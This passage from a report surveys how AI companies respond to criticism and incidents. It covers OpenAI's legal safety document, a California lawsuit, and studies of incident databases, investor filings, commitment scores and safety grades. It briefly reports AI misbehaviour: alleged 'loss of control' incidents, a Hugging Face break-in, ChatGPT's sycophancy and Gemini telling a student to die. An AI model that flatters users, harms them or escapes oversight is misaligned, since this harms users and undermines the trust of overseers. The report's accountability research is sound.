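OpenAI's legal document is broader than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore count, but would fall short of the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework. The legal document also restores persuasion as a category, under the EU's name of "harmful manipulation", but does not restore a threshold that could block a model. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and still prefers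 monitoring after release to testing before it.

The legal document is vaguer about what OpenAI must do. Its section on risk describes three tiers of cyber capability but, unlike the Preparedness Framework, does not attach particular safeguards to each. For example, it has no counterpart to the requirement disputed in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. OpenAI has not said that it wanted to limit what a court could enforce, and a company may have good reason to keep experimental rules separate from legal duties. But if California can hold OpenAI only to the document the company designated, the Preparedness Framework's more specific promises remain voluntary.

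California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI then announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its unreleased models and safeguards from inside the company. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised outside tests only where it considered them warranted and "available and feasible". It linked the new access to a voluntary accord on safety controls that it and five other companies had signed at the White House in September.

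## What systematic studies found about replies and follow-through

The episodes so far are not a random sample, since most became well known partly because of how the company answered. Some researchers have used databases of AI incidents to count what happened after each one. Others have scored companies on their safety practices or analysed how they write about safety. The incident counts include Tesla crashes and police use of facial recognition, so they cover AI companies in general more than the five frontier developers. The scores are more relevant, but they mostly measure what a company discloses.

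### How often companies answer at all

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a volunteer-run repository of AI incidents and controversies. In 541 of them (51%), the party responsible for the harm made a public statement. That count includes any statement, whether an apology, a justification or a flat denial.

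A stricter definition gives a much smaller number. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) used a similar collection, the AI Incident Database, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports about them in March 2025. Since 2023 its editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from whoever built or ran the system. Only 48 incidents had a tagged report. The researchers read the 163 tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition. Many described what victims, parents or legislators had done, and others quoted a company answering a journalist or regulator, often to blame a customer or supplier.

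That left five official responses, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and Google's admission on X that Gemini had produced inaccurate historical images. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies said they intended to learn but did not explain what they had learned. OpenAI's longer post-mortem on ChatGPT's flattery would have been an exception, but it was published two months after the researchers downloaded their data.

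The two results are compatible because a press officer's answer to a reporter counts as a statement in the first study but not as an official response in the second. Google's early defence of Gemini 2.5 Pro consisted mostly of such answers.

Richards and colleagues also concluded that having a known company to blame does not make a response more likely. One known organisation, often a large technology company, had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents where nobody knew who was responsible, mostly involving deepfakes, made up 9% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a tagged response.

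This comparison is weaker than it looks because it shows where the public demanded action more than where companies answered. An unknown developer cannot issue an official response, so the tags on those incidents must record other people's reactions. The numbers are also small. The 33% represents 16 of 48 incidents, and about 22 would have matched the rate for the whole database. The researchers also warn that the database overrepresents surprising stories, English-language media and the interests of a few prolific contributors.

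### What happened besides the statement

Xiao and colleagues sorted what followed each incident into ten kinds of action. The table leaves out public outcry, which companies do not initiate:

| Action | Share of incidents | Share in which an AI company took it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by the responsible party | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| Investigation | 33.7% | 6.8% |
| Lawsuit | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 11.4% | 9.2% |
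| Fine, criminal charge, dismissal or other penalty | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| Change to the system's design | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| Change in law or policy | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Compensation | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| Discontinued product or feature | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The researchers also found some "remedy" in 15% of incidents and some "reform" in 28%, but neither total measures how often companies followed through. Remedy covers compensation and penalties, and regulators or courts imposed nearly all the penalties. Reform includes new laws as well as changes to products. The 10.3% for design changes comes closer, though a company can also follow through by withdrawing a product or rewriting a policy.

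Companies made statements in 489 incidents and changed a design in 109, but the published totals do not show how often both happened in the same incident. The share of incidents with a statement that also had a design change could be anywhere from zero, if companies made all their design changes without saying anything, to 22%, if every change came with a statement.

How bleak the findings look also depends on what counts as an outcome. Before any automated coding, the researchers identified 671 incidents (63%) with a tangible result beyond words. That group includes investigations with consequences, which helps explain why it is much larger than the groups with remedy or reform.

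### A language model as coder

Xiao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to sort 1,060 incidents into ten categories because doing it by hand would have taken too long. They had developed the categories by reading 200 incidents themselves. The model first listed who had done what, based on each incident's summary and the linked news articles. Then, for each category, it marked whether the action had occurred, named the kind of actor responsible and supplied the supporting evidence. The sample prompt instructed the model to include only what the text stated explicitly.

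To check the results, three people coded a sample of 200 incidents, 20 for each category. The model's labels matched theirs 87% of the time on whether an action had occurred and 79% of the time on who had taken it. Agreement on the action ranged from 80% for investigations, compensation and design changes to 95% for lawsuits, penalties and changes in law or policy. The human coders agreed with one another 93% of the time on actions and 90% on actors.

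An accuracy of 80% matters more for a rare action than for a common one. For compensation, the model got four of the 20 test cases wrong. If it had flagged ten of those cases and all four mistakes were false alarms, only about 39 of the 65 incidents in which it found compensation would actually involve it, or 3.7% of all incidents. If the mistakes were cases it had missed, the true figure would be above 6.1%. The published accuracy scores do not separate the two kinds of error. Statements would be far more common than compensation in either case, but a difference of a few percentage points between two rare actions might not hold.

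News coverage also limits the data. Companies' statements are easy to find, but journalists have nothing to report when a company quietly changes its training after an incident, so the true rate of design changes is probably higher than the recorded rate.

### What companies told their investors

Companies with shares on a US stock exchange must describe their material risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and misleading statements there can bring legal liability. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to test whether companies acknowledge AI harms. They collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after.

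The researchers assigned each incident to one of 24 types of risk and checked whether the company named that type before the incident and in its next filing. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about that type of risk, so the incident counts as covered. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet named no matching risk before or after, so that incident counts as missed.

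Half of the 1,901 incidents were missed in this sense, and 44.5% were covered both before and after. The filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made an error or came under attack, but only 2% of those involving harms to society such as disinformation or concentrated power. Allmendinger and colleagues say this gap exists because a faulty product can lead to lawsuits and lost sales for the company, while few individuals can sue over damage to public debate.

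Companies rarely changed their filings in response to a particular incident. In 1,049 incidents, the company had not previously named the type of risk involved, and it added that risk afterwards in only 9% of them. The figure was 12% for Alphabet and 6% for Meta. Across all 1,901 incidents, companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases and revised an existing warning to mention it in 23.

Disclosure has nevertheless improved, with the share of missed incidents falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies began naming more AI risks at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers think a shared shock explains this better than any single rule. A company's new warning may therefore be part of an industry-wide trend, even when it follows criticism of that company.

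The researchers also used language models, both from Anthropic, to code the data. On 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A larger limitation is that a warning counts as matching an incident if both involve the same type of risk. A general warning that AI may produce harmful content would therefore cover the Gemini incident without telling investors much about it. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

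### Scores for keeping the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tested follow-through more directly. They turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations or offers rewards for finding flaws. A company got a point for each yes supported by its own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

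The 16 signatories averaged 53%, from 83% for OpenAI down to 13% for Apple. xAI had not signed, so it has no score. The other four frontier developers did better than average:

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
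| Rewards for reporting flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Help with society's challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| All 30 questions | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 53% |

Security of model weights was the weakest area. Its average is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in the detailed results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed results but is listed in the introduction as scoring zero. Low scores in this area may reflect secrecy as much as weak security. The highest average, for marking AI-generated content, is also misleading. Several companies got full marks because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark.

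A high score did not guarantee good conduct later. Google earned 86% for public reporting, but three months after the cut-off date it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. Wang and colleagues gave credit for such steps even when a company also did things that contradicted them. They did not use leaks or press reports, so Meta's internal arguments over romantic chatbots for minors could not have affected its score, even though they took place within the period covered.

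In *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?*, Moreno and Aaronson (2025) looked beyond the companies' publications and evaluated ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek against the responsible AI principles their makers advocate. They found "significant gaps between corporate rhetoric and practice".

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, publishes an index that grades AI companies about every six months. It is the only one of these assessments that covers all five frontier developers and repeats often enough to show change:

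| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | D | D | F | 0.65 |

For the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, weighing the indicators as they thought best, and the institute averaged their grades.

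Most of the changes in the table are too small to mean much. On the American scale that the index uses, a C+ requires 2.3, which OpenAI missed by 0.02. Google DeepMind kept its C by 0.01, and Meta reached D+ by 0.02. xAI's decline is the clearest change, since a D requires at least 1.0 and the company now scores 0.65. But the institute had added two indicators since December, one on military use and one on how companies handle serious incidents, so even a company that changed nothing could have received a different grade.

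The index's closest measure of how companies reply to criticism is its indicator on incidents. This is one of nine indicators in an area called "current harms", which also covers benchmark results, watermarking and privacy. Anthropic received a B- in that area, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D- and xAI an F. Because each grade covers the whole area, the grades do not show which company handled its incidents best.

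The institute's campaigning also affects what it measures. Companies can gain credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and for answering its survey. xAI was the only one of the five that did not answer in 2026. That could have lowered its grade in two ways, because it missed both the credit for answering and the chance to supply evidence that was not public. The panel's views also affect the grades, because reviewers who worried less about extinction might have graded more generously in "existential safety", where no company did better than D+.

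The reviewers did sometimes consider a company's conduct as well as its documents. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI had promised two years earlier to stop enforcing most of its own non-disparagement agreements.

### How the companies write about safety

A company can more easily do what it says in a reply if it also decides what safety means. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and used the top 25 relevant results from each. They then analyzed what the companies discussed and how they presented it.

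De and colleagues distinguish responsibility for preventing future harm from accountability for past harm. The companies wrote at length about responsibility, which they divided among themselves, users, governments and civil society. They were much vaguer about who would have to explain a particular harm and face consequences for it. Google, for instance, advised governments to be cautious about changing liability rules for AI. The companies also described safety as a continuous process that nobody could complete before release, which makes it harder to say that a release was unsafe.

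The pattern fits some of the replies in earlier episodes, such as OpenAI's April 2023 post about learning from real-world use, but it fits others badly. In its post-mortem on sycophancy, for example, OpenAI described a specific decision and called it wrong. Close reading of this kind can identify a habit of language but does not measure how common it is, and the study started from the view that corporate language serves corporate power. The sample excludes Meta and xAI. It also excludes posts on X, press statements and court filings, where companies gave many of their most revealing answers.

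### Why a base rate says little about one resignation

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, Altman answered on X the same day. Only 51% of incidents in AIAAIC drew any statement, so OpenAI might seem to have been more responsive than usual.

However, the average hides large differences between incidents. Suppose 100 of 1,000 incidents make international news and 95 of those draw a statement, while the other 900 get little coverage and 415 of them draw one. The overall rate would be 51%, but the rate for prominent incidents would be 95%. Leike was a senior figure whose posts reporters covered immediately, so his resignation belongs with the prominent incidents, and on these invented figures a reply was almost certain.

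A resignation also differs from the events in the database, most of which concern harm from a system already in use, such as a car that crashed or a chatbot that gave bad advice. Leike complained about priorities and computing power. OpenAI could not address that by recalling a product or refunding a customer, so the rates for those actions are not a useful comparison either.

Even a suitable rate would give very different replies equal weight. Altman's admission that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and xAI's automatic message accusing the "legacy media" of lying would each count as one statement.

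A fair comparison would list the safety researchers who left frontier developers and criticised them publicly, and record what each asked for, how the company replied and what it did over the following year. The list would be short. If it had 20 names, one more reply would raise the response rate by five percentage points, so the details of each case would be more informative than the percentage.

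### Questions the studies leave open

None of these studies can show whether criticism caused a change, because none compares companies that faced a particular criticism with similar companies that did not. The study of securities filings comes closest, since it follows the same companies before and after an incident.

The studies also cannot show how often critics got what they asked for, because none of them recorded the request. A company that answers a demand for outside testing with a new advisory council has made a change, but not the one its critics wanted. The databases omit criticism that no journalist reported and complaints that companies settled privately. If companies respond mainly to criticism that the press reports, the databases overstate how responsive they are.

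The studies also did not check whether individual changes lasted. Xiao and colleagues recorded whether a company had changed a design or discontinued a feature, but noted that it is often unclear whether a discontinued feature stays discontinued. xAI's publication of Grok's prompts would count as a change in such a study, although the company later stopped updating the published prompts.
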